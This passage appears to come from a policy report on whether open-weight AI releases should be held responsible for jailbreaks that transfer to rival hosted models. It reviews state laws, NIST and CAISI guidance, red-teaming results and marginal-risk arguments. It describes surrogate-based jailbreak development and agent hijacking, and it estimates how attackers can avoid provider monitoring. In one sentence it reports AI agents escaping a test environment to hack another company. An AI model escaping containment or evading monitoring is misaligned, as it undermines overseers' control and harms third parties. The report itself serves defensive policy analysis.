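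Open-weight developers and their supporters objected mainly to making developers responsible for things they could not control. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases because a developer can't foresee or prevent everything people do with downloaded weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, which is impossible once copies are on other people's machines. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled, but did not remove the wider objection. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight California members of Congress also intervened over the bill.

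These objections are even stronger for jailbreaks that transfer to another company's model. A developer can study how its own model behaves after someone modifies it, but it can't control the safeguards on a competitor's server or test the competitor's future models.

Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message, that a rule based on size and cost could give false reassurance because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This describes the surrogate problem well, but the law he signed a year later still uses a computation threshold.

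### The RAISE Act as New York first signed it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. The signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), is the closest any of these states came to a rule that could stop a model's release because its jailbreaks carry over to closed models.

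It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a large developer "caused or materially enabled" by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through serious criminal conduct by "an artificial intelligence model" acting without meaningful human intervention. For weapons, the text did not specify which model had to help, or even that a model had to help directly. Harm through a rival's jailbroken chatbot fits this wording better than it fits California's.

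But an attacker who uses a surrogate is an intervening human, and the text had a special test for that. The developer's activities counted as the cause only if all of the following were true:

- they were "a substantial factor" in the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

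The word "probable" would have been the main difficulty. It is foreseeable, and perhaps even probable, that someone will use a new open model to look for jailbreaks, but it is much harder to call it probable that one of those people will then build a weapon. The last condition also fits open weights poorly. A staged release might count as a safety protocol, but better refusals would not help much, because an attacker can study the model with or without them.

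The text also treated a model as a frontier model if someone made it by distilling a larger frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, even if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. Distillation can make a surrogate more like its target, so this provision would have covered some of the most worrying small models, provided the developer had also spent more than $100 million training frontier models overall.

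The reporting rule covered "malicious use" of a model's weights if that use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. So if a developer learned that someone had used its published weights to jailbreak a leading hosted model, it might have had to tell the state within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

### The amended RAISE Act

Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, about a week before she signed the replacement, so it may briefly have been in force. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models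 without adequate specificity".

Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the old article and adopts California's definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It drops the release ban, the test for intervening humans and the rule on distilled models.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
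| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Link between developer and harm | "materially contribute" | "caused or materially enabled" | "materially contribute" |
| Ban on releases that are too risky | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

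Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement can delay a release, but not because the model is risky. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

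The amended Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. In a transfer case, the surrogate's developer would use this argument to blame the host's weak safeguards, the host would use it to blame the surrogate's release, and both would blame the attacker. The Act doesn't specify how to divide responsibility.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act, and it can consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask large developers whether they had tested for jailbreak transfer and what they found. This would not require a new law, but it would cover only models above the threshold.

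### A transferred jailbreak under both laws

Suppose that in February 2027 a company called Alder publishes the weights of a frontier model. A rival, Birch, runs a more capable frontier model on its own servers. Both are large frontier developers operating in California and New York. An attacker uses Alder's weights to develop a jailbreak, and it works on Birch's model, which then gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

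Before release, Alder must assess whether its own model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose its tests show that the model would not help someone make a weapon. If its framework covers only capabilities, Alder can publish that result, file its New York disclosure and release the weights. It has probably complied with both laws, even though nobody has checked how the release affects Birch.

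Birch must also have assessed its own model, found the dangerous capability and described the safeguards that limit it. Both states require Birch's framework to address whether those safeguards are adequate. Neither specifically requires Birch to test them against attacks developed on open models, or to test again when Alder publishes. Birch must review the framework yearly, but otherwise chooses its own criteria for updating it.

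What happens next depends on whether anyone is hurt. Both laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

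Only the item on catastrophic risk fits a transferred jailbreak, and it requires actual harm. If the police arrest the attacker before the weapon is ready, neither company has to report anything, even if Birch finds the whole conversation in its logs. The same is probably true if the attack injures 30 people, because that is below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

If the attack seriously injures 60 people, Birch must report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York's deadline is 72 hours after Birch determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because some of the chemical is missing, both laws require Birch to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

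| | Alder, which published the weights | Birch, which hosted the model |
|---|---|---|
| Must have assessed | Its own model's capabilities; transfer only if its framework includes it | Its own model's capabilities and the adequacy of its safeguards |
| Must have published | A framework, and a report summarising its assessments | The same |
| Must report if nobody is hurt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Must report if 60 people are seriously injured | The incident, on the wider reading, if it learns of the link | The incident |

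Alder's duty to report is less certain. A frontier developer must report an incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". On the wider reading of catastrophic risk, the incident pertains to Alder's model as well as Birch's, because Alder's deployment materially contributed to the harm, but on the narrower reading it pertains only to Birch's. On either reading, Alder may never learn that its model was linked to the incident.

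Alder could learn about the attack from the news and find out only months later that the jailbreak came from its model. On a literal reading, New York's 72-hour deadline might have passed long before then. A regulator would presumably count the 72 hours from when Alder learned of the connection.

In both states, members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the authorities. Birch or an outside researcher could do so if they traced the jailbreak to Alder's weights. California's Office of Emergency Services may review such a report but doesn't have to. Neither law has an equivalent channel for jailbreaks that have not yet hurt anyone.

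### Illinois and the first year of enforcement

Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls their definitions nearly identical, so the analysis of jailbreak transfer is likely to be much the same in Illinois. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only these three states with such laws.

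The main addition in Illinois is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could catch a company that promised to test whether jailbreaks transfer and didn't, but would have no such commitment to check if the company's framework never mentioned transfer.

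California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. That year, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Although the incident did not involve a transferred jailbreak, the state's response is the clearest sign of how officials read the law. If an intrusion into another company was not reportable, a jailbreak of another company's chatbot would have little chance of qualifying unless it led to mass harm. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

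The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its latest models, despite committing to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint is not an enforcement action, but it raises the question of how far a company's own promises bind it. Any promise to test whether jailbreaks transfer to other models would depend on the same part of the law, and so on the attorney general's willingness to enforce it.

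Official guidance so far is mostly practical. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists where developers should send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Larger questions remain open, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that early answers will shape the system for years. If California's officials want frameworks to cover jailbreak transfer, this would be a good time to say so.

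California may also go further. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed two laws that set up a system of independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

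These proposals are not yet law. State-set standards could require a transfer test. If they did apply to all AI companies, they could also cover surrogate models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A shutdown order would work on Birch's model but not on downloaded copies of Alder's.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. A December 2025 executive order set out to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't normally displace a state statute without authority from Congress. AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws* (2026) reported in May that there was no federal pre-emption statute and state laws still applied.

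Congress was still debating bills in November. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of one, the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as including a "federal floor" on AI legislation. A floor would normally let states keep stricter rules, whereas full pre-emption would remove them.

An executive order created a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order set no computing threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The scheme therefore has more room than the state laws to cover a model because it is a good surrogate for attacking closed models, though developers could decline to take part.

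## What safety institutes tell developers to assess

The state laws let developers decide how to assess their models, so a developer might look for official advice before writing its framework. The obvious source is a government safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises companies on managing their risks. These institutes can't block a release, but their staff study jailbreaks, so they are the most likely official source of advice to check whether a release endangers other companies' models.

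The fullest American advice is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The main text, cyber appendix and notes don't mention jailbreaks that transfer from one company's model to another's, but several recommendations are broad enough to cover them.

### A draft that NIST seems never to have finished

The institute published a first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, was easier for developers of open models to apply, and added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Comments on it closed on 15 March.

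By then the draft had lost much of its basis. It relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had changed its name again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

There is no sign that the second draft was finalized or formally withdrawn. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, still lists that draft and invites comments by the old deadline. The series has continued, but NIST describes AI 800-3 as a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and AI 800-4 as a collection of findings from workshops and a literature review, so neither looks like a replacement.

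The centre could still finish the draft, since its tasks, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping to develop security guidelines and voluntary standards. Its evaluations are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Jailbreak transfer could qualify, since researchers have demonstrated it many times, but the page doesn't mention transfer or the draft.

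### Writing a threat profile for transfer

Like NTIA's report, the draft covers only large models that have dangerous abilities or could easily gain them. That leaves out the 7- and 8-billion-parameter surrogates used in many transfer experiments, as well as larger models that are good surrogates but have no dangerous abilities of their own.

A developer with a covered model begins by listing threat profiles, ideally before training. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities help with each task, and the resulting harm. The institute's examples concern direct misuse, but a developer could use the same format for jailbreaks that transfer to closed models.

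| Part of the profile | Direct misuse of the released model | Attack on another company's hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | A criminal group that wants malicious software | The same group |
| Chain of tasks | Strip the safeguards, get the software, use it | Develop a jailbreak on the released model, use it on the hosted model, get the software, use it |
| What the released model contributes | It writes the software | It resembles the hosted model closely enough to practise on |
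| Harm | Damage to the group's victims | The same, or worse if the hosted model is more capable |

The third row is hard to fill in because Practice 1.2 calls for "the relevance of model capabilities to each task", and a surrogate may be useful without being especially capable. A developer who read this literally might leave the cell blank and drop the profile. The institute's wording is looser elsewhere. Its glossary refers to how an attacker "could use the model", and according to its introduction, misuse risk does not depend on the model alone.

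Later steps build on the profiles, much as tests under the EU code build on scenarios. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to estimate the risk for each profile and then measure the capabilities found to be risky. If no profile describes an attack on a hosted model, no later step will prompt the developer to test for one.

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests rating attackers on their ability to "access and use foundation models", including their ability to circumvent safeguards. That wording covers other developers' models too. A good new surrogate would improve this ability against every hosted model it resembles, so an assessor who rated attackers with and without the release would detect the change. However, the appendix treats the ability as a characteristic of the attacker and doesn't suggest that a release might change it.

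### Which baseline the institute uses

The guidelines apply only to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Practice 1.3 tells developers to compare their model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. This comparison has the same weakness as NTIA's comparison between open and closed models. The existing tools include hosted models, which the release itself may make easier to misuse.

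The cyber appendix contains a better method. An assessor first estimates how much harm a type of cybercrime already causes, then works out how much the new model would add. In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of each criminal operation. An operation that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so a group can carry out five in the time it used to need for four. If harm rises in proportion, the new total is 1.25 times the baseline and the model's misuse risk is 0.25 times the baseline. (The institute warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so neat, because each extra target may be harder to attack, or because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.)

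The same arithmetic applies to transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of cybercrime costs $200 million a year, and that a tenth of the damage comes from attacks that need help from a jailbroken hosted model. If a newly released surrogate doubles the number of those attacks that succeed, the annual cost rises by $20 million, or 0.1 times the baseline. Because the baseline is total harm, the result is the same whichever company's model helped the criminals.

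For rare catastrophes, the appendix suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood, which also compares a world with the new model to a world without it. In both methods, however, the institute attributes the increase to a "model capability". A strict reader would leave out the $20 million, since it doesn't come from anything the open model can do for a user. Replacing "capability" with "release" would be enough to include it.

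### Whose safeguards the recommendations protect

Four recommendations come close to covering jailbreak transfer. Three mainly help a company protect its own model, and only one gives a developer much reason to consider how its release affects other companies' models.

Under Practice 1.3, a developer should update its risk estimates "if changes in the broader ecosystem" make harm more or less likely. For a company that hosts a model, a rival's open release could easily be such a change, and the company should then reconsider how well its safeguards will hold. But the practice does not direct the rival to assess whether jailbreaks found on its open model will work on other companies' models, because it covers how outside changes affect the risk from a developer's own model.

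Another recommendation, that developers should account for "existing mitigations and barriers" such as the difficulty of getting physical materials, fits the rival's position better. A hosted model's refusals are also a barrier to harm, so if a release would weaken them, a risk estimate that treated them as fixed would be too low. This may be the best argument in the draft for assessing whether jailbreaks transfer, but the institute's examples are physical resources and society's preparedness, and few developers would think of a competitor's chatbot.

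Practice 4.2 concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers should consider what information may become public about how to circumvent those safeguards, whether they would hear of it before the public does, and how quickly they could respond. They should also compare their testers' resources with those of a realistic attacker and make up for any gap. A company hosting a model could reasonably conclude that its testers need good open-weight surrogates, because attackers have them. But the practice concerns only the safeguards of the model being tested, so an open-weight developer could follow it in full without testing prompts on anyone else's model.

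Practice 5.3 suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in use. After release, attackers may learn new ways to misuse the model or get around its safeguards, and the margin can allow for this. For a hosted model, those new ways could include jailbreaks developed on surrogates that don't exist yet.

For an open model, a margin helps only if it is large enough to cover risks that the estimate left out, and a modest one may not be. Suppose a developer estimates $1 million of expected harm from direct misuse and adds 50% for uncertainty, so it plans for $1.5 million. If the release also added $4 million of expected harm through a hosted model, as in the earlier example of the first open model of its kind, the $500,000 margin would cover only an eighth of that added harm.

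Practice 5.3 is also how the draft influences release decisions. A developer that can't adequately manage the risk should decide whether to modify or delay deployment. This would apply to jailbreak transfer as much as to any other risk, provided the developer had included it in its risk assessment.

A few recommendations extend beyond the developer's own model. Developers should share verified reports of misuse with other model developers and, where safe, share threat profiles across the industry. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends that developers promise not to sue good-faith outside safety researchers or restrict their accounts. If the companies that host leading models made that promise, an open-weight developer could hire independent researchers to test whether jailbreaks transfer, with less fear of losing access. It is less clear whether the promise would protect a competitor's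 own staff.

### Staged release

The draft's table of possible safeguards includes releasing a model in stages. A developer might first offer the model through a programming interface, to see how people use it, and publish the weights later. Or it might start with a small audience and widen access gradually. The institute notes that developers have very few options for reversing a release once the weights are widely available.

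During a period of hosted access, a developer could learn a lot about direct misuse by watching what users ask for, but less about jailbreaks that carry over to closed models. Customers who query a model are not inspecting its weights, and the developer's logs might not show that someone was practising for an attack on another service. A stage in which a few trusted outsiders have the weights would be more useful for studying transfer, but they would need to include the companies whose models are most at risk.

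The cyber appendix already makes this kind of argument for ordinary software. If a model is very good at finding security flaws, its developer could give it to verified defenders first, so that they can fix some flaws before attackers find them. The institute acknowledges that this has limits, because organisations are slow to install security updates and many old systems can no longer receive them.

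A few weeks' notice would help more with hosted AI models than with software on millions of separate machines, because the provider runs the model on its own servers and can change the filters for every user at once. New filters still take time to test, and retraining a model takes longer. The draft doesn't make this comparison, and its examples of trusted early users are cybersecurity professionals and verified organisations and developers.

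### What the institute had read

The institute's draft does not address transfer, although its 111 endnotes cite at least three works that describe it. The draft cites these works only to support other points.

Note 16 cites a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues, in which prompts that worked on small open models also worked on hosted ones. The institute uses it to show that safeguards are brittle, because a model that refuses a request may comply when an attacker rewords it or adds text. That is a fair reading, but it leaves out the transfer between models, which is part of the paper's title. Note 5 cites NTIA's report as a source on marginal risk, though the report also warned about attacks on proprietary models. Note 50 cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* to support giving access only to users who pose less risk, though the paper also says that releasing one model can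 expose weaknesses in others.

The cyber appendix notes that criminals may use hacking techniques to reach models and get around their protections, and it advises companies to test those protections against adversaries of realistic skill. It also tells them to watch forums, news reports and security advisories for misuse of their own or similar models. These steps help a company defend the models it runs, but the appendix still doesn't address whether publishing one model gives attackers an advantage against another.

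NIST describes jailbreaks that carry over to closed models in AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but leaves them out of its advice on releasing models.

Timing partly explains this, because the current edition of the taxonomy appeared two months after the draft. But an earlier edition already existed, and the draft's notes do not cite it, though they cite several other NIST publications. The two documents also have different purposes. The taxonomy sorts attacks so that engineers can recognise and discuss them. An engineer defending a hosted model will find transfer attacks in it, but someone deciding whether to publish weights has no particular reason to read it.

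### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Since 2025 the American centre has published more test results than advice. Many of the results concern Chinese open-weight models, which are obvious candidates for surrogates. The centre has often compared these models with leading closed models, but it has not reported whether jailbreaks developed on the open-weight models work on the closed ones.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on the most recent of these tests, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examines a model from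 the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Results published | What testers found about its safeguards | Transfer to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Under a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | Not reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No jailbreak results reported | Not reported |
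| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | It refused most malicious cyber requests, even under a public jailbreak, but never refused to develop exploits as an agent | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Its safeguards did not stop it attempting offensive cyber tasks | Not reported |

These results cover attacks on the open model itself. They help a business choose a model for its own products, but they are little help in judging misuse by a determined attacker, who can remove the safeguards altogether. CAISI acknowledges this for GLM-5.2 and calls its figures a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. What an attacker learns from defeating those safeguards is more relevant to whether jailbreaks transfer to closed models.

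The GLM-5.2 assessment came close to measuring whether attacks transfer to closed models. CAISI ran the model from downloaded weights on its own servers. It used an automated system to develop prompt-injection attacks on AI agents, which it calls agent hijacking, and tailored them to each model. In the same set of tests, it attacked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards that ordinary customers get in place. To measure transfer, CAISI would only have had to try its GLM-5.2 attacks on the two hosted models.

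CAISI could also have measured how much the open model helps in attacking a hosted one. Over five independent runs, it recorded how often its best attack on each model succeeded as the system tried more candidates. It could have repeated the runs on a hosted model, starting from the attacks that worked on GLM-5.2, and used any reduction in the number of tries to estimate the open model's contribution. Most published experiments on transfer lack this comparison. The result would have been narrow, because the automated test used one malicious task and one way of delivering the hidden instructions, but it would have taken little extra work.

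The evaluations do help show how much attackers stand to gain from jailbreaking a closed model. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests. The 11.5-step gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models therefore roughly measures what an attacker could gain by getting past such safeguards on a hosted model instead of using the best open one.

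### Where the institutes did measure transfer

Both institutes have helped to measure transfer elsewhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies. The 13 target models included closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The 464 participants made 67,634 submissions. About one in eight succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

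The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack often worked across many models and settings, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. It also reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round.

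The second result is mildly reassuring for the companies with the best-defended hosted models, because if open models are usually easier to attack, success against them may be weak evidence that an attack would work on hosted ones. DeepSeek R1-0528 answered nearly every malicious request under a common jailbreak, so an attacker would not have learned much from defeating it. GLM-5.2 resisted tailored hijacking for longer than the other open models CAISI tested, which might make it a better surrogate, but it was still hijacked sooner than the American closed models.

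Officials and researchers generally encourage open-weight developers to make their models more resistant to attack. But if attacks on robust models transfer best, a more resistant open model could also be more useful for developing attacks on closed models. That would be a poor reason to publish a weak model, but it would give developers that had improved their safeguards more reason to test for transfer.

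How far the pattern extends is uncertain. The competition tested hijacking, and its participants used a web page and didn't inspect any weights. CAISI's account doesn't separate attacks that began on open models from those that began on closed ones. The jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 3 Pro nearly half the time came from Qwen2.5-14B, which was presumably not very robust.

UK AISI also took part in the *STACK* experiment, in which some attacks developed entirely on a stand-in system got through layered filters. Like the competition, it is research a developer could use to design a test, but it isn't an instruction to run one.

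CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, says one of the hard problems facing evaluators is understanding how attacks do and do not transfer between models. But its published assessments of individual open-weight models have not addressed transfer.

### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, links open weights to attacks on closed models more directly than the American draft does. It says that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in closed ones, and that these weaknesses are harder to find without an open model.

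Experiments clearly support the claim that attackers can use open models to find jailbreaks that also work on closed models, but few have tested how much harder finding them is for an attacker who can only query the closed model.

The report is written for policymakers but covers transfer in only two sentences. A government would learn from them that the risk exists, but not how to weigh it against the benefits of a release or who should do the testing.

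### Answers to the four questions

The only institute document that advises on release doesn't mention jailbreaks that transfer from open-weight to closed models. Some of the institutes' other documents do, but they have no role in release decisions.

| Document | Names transfer? | Reaches likely surrogates? | Requires an assessment of it? | Lets it affect release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines | No | Only large models with dangerous capabilities | No, though several recommendations could cover it | Yes, if the developer has counted it |
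| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Yes | Yes, it discusses open-weight models generally | No | No |
| Assessments of Chinese open-weight models | No | Yes, the most capable ones | No, and none reports a test of it | No |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Yes, for hijacking attacks | Some, alongside closed models | No, but the researchers measured it | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes, it discusses open-weight models generally | No | No |

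Every "no" in the third column would remain even if the documents were clearer, because none of these bodies can require a developer to do anything. A better draft could still have influenced what developers assess. The state laws and the EU code leave companies a lot of room to choose their own methods, and a company that must defend its choices to a regulator has a reason to follow official advice where it exists.

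### Testing before the weights are public

Institutes can sometimes test an open model before its weights are released, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July, but they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

Even then, the institutes might have been able to run a limited transfer test, because testers can develop some jailbreaks using only prompts and the model's answers, as researchers did with gpt-oss-120B. The institutes could not have tried attacks that require inspecting the weights. They also could not have stopped the release, but an early warning would have given the companies at risk a few days to prepare.

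The US government may soon test advanced models more regularly before release, under a voluntary scheme the White House has been drawing up. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the scheme would leave out open models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that officials were preparing to include powerful open models in the scheme's cybersecurity tests.

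Outsiders can't check which version prevailed, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the framework covers open models, a transfer test would fit among the cybersecurity tests. Government testers would be better placed than a competitor to run one, since they could ask the hosted models' providers for permission and warn them privately about any jailbreak that worked.

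## Whether a release should answer for attacks on other companies' models

Regulators could be right to leave transferred jailbreaks to the companies under attack, or they could be overlooking a harm that open releases cause. Few people have argued this question directly. Most of the arguments come from the wider debate over open weights, and some apply differently when the harm happens on another company's servers.

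### Costs that fall on other people

The economic case for counting transferred attacks against a release is that one company decides whether to publish the weights, while others bear the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. When an attack transfers to another company's model, that company pays to repair its safeguards, and the public suffers the worst of the harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks. They don't say whether anyone used a surrogate model, but the reports show how serious the harm could be when safeguards fail.

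Defenders of open release reply that it also creates benefits the developer doesn't capture. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, told NTIA that small firms depend heavily on free models they can adapt, so limits on those models could hurt them most. A regulator that charged developers for harm to outsiders but ignored benefits to outsiders would discourage too many releases. The hosted provider also shares some responsibility, since it built the dangerous capability and sells access to it.

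Both replies are good reasons not to hold the releasing developer fully responsible for the harm from these attacks, but they don't justify ignoring it, because nobody can weigh the benefits of a release against a harm that hasn't been estimated.

### A release that nobody can undo

The developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but OpenAI can't do the same for the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. People were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

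The irreversibility of a release matters somewhat less for transfer than for direct misuse. An open model stripped of its safeguards stays as capable as it was on the day of release, but a surrogate is useful only while it resembles its target. Once the hosted provider retrains or replaces its model, old jailbreaks may stop working and the old surrogate may become a poor guide. The distillation experiments suggest that attackers can restore some of the resemblance by training the published weights on the new model's answers. So the effect of a release on hosted models may fade, but this isn't guaranteed. Irreversibility is still a good reason to do any checking before the release.

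### Practice that the provider can't see

Bengio and colleagues' argument is that a surrogate lets attackers look for flaws away from the hosted provider's monitoring.

One weakness of the argument is that the attacker must eventually send the jailbreak to the hosted model, where the provider has a chance to catch it. Another is that providers may be worse at monitoring than the argument assumes. For example, they can't easily tell whether someone looking for software flaws is a criminal or a security engineer. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors warn against assuming that closed releases are safer without examining their safeguards.

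A rough calculation suggests that practising on a surrogate, out of the provider's sight, helps attackers most against the providers that monitor best. Suppose each suspicious query has an independent 5% chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker who needs 80 queries has a 98% chance of being banned, while one who practises on a surrogate and needs only five has a 23% chance. If the provider monitors badly and the chance per query is only 0.1%, those risks fall to 8% and 0.5%, so even the attacker without a surrogate would probably avoid a ban. These numbers are invented, and an attacker with many accounts would do better in every case.

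### Whether one more surrogate adds anything

Probably the most common objection is that attackers already have plenty of open models. Kapoor and colleagues' framework for marginal risk gives a way to examine it. They designed the framework for misuse of the open model itself, and none of the seven kinds of misuse they survey is an attack on another company's model, but its six steps fit transfer well:

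1. **Threat:** say who might attack which hosted models, with what resources, and how the new weights would help.
2. **Existing risk:** estimate how often these attackers already succeed with query access and older surrogates.
3. **Existing defences:** examine the hosted models' refusals, filters, monitoring and bans.
4. **Marginal risk:** measure how much more often the attackers succeed with the new weights.
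5. **Ease of defence:** ask how quickly hosted providers could block the new attacks.
6. **Uncertainty:** state the assumptions behind each answer.

The objection is a prediction that the fourth step will produce a small number. Leading developers already reason this way about their own safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its framework at the time, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework had a similar provision, but required the company to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Someone releasing one more surrogate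 could make almost the same argument.

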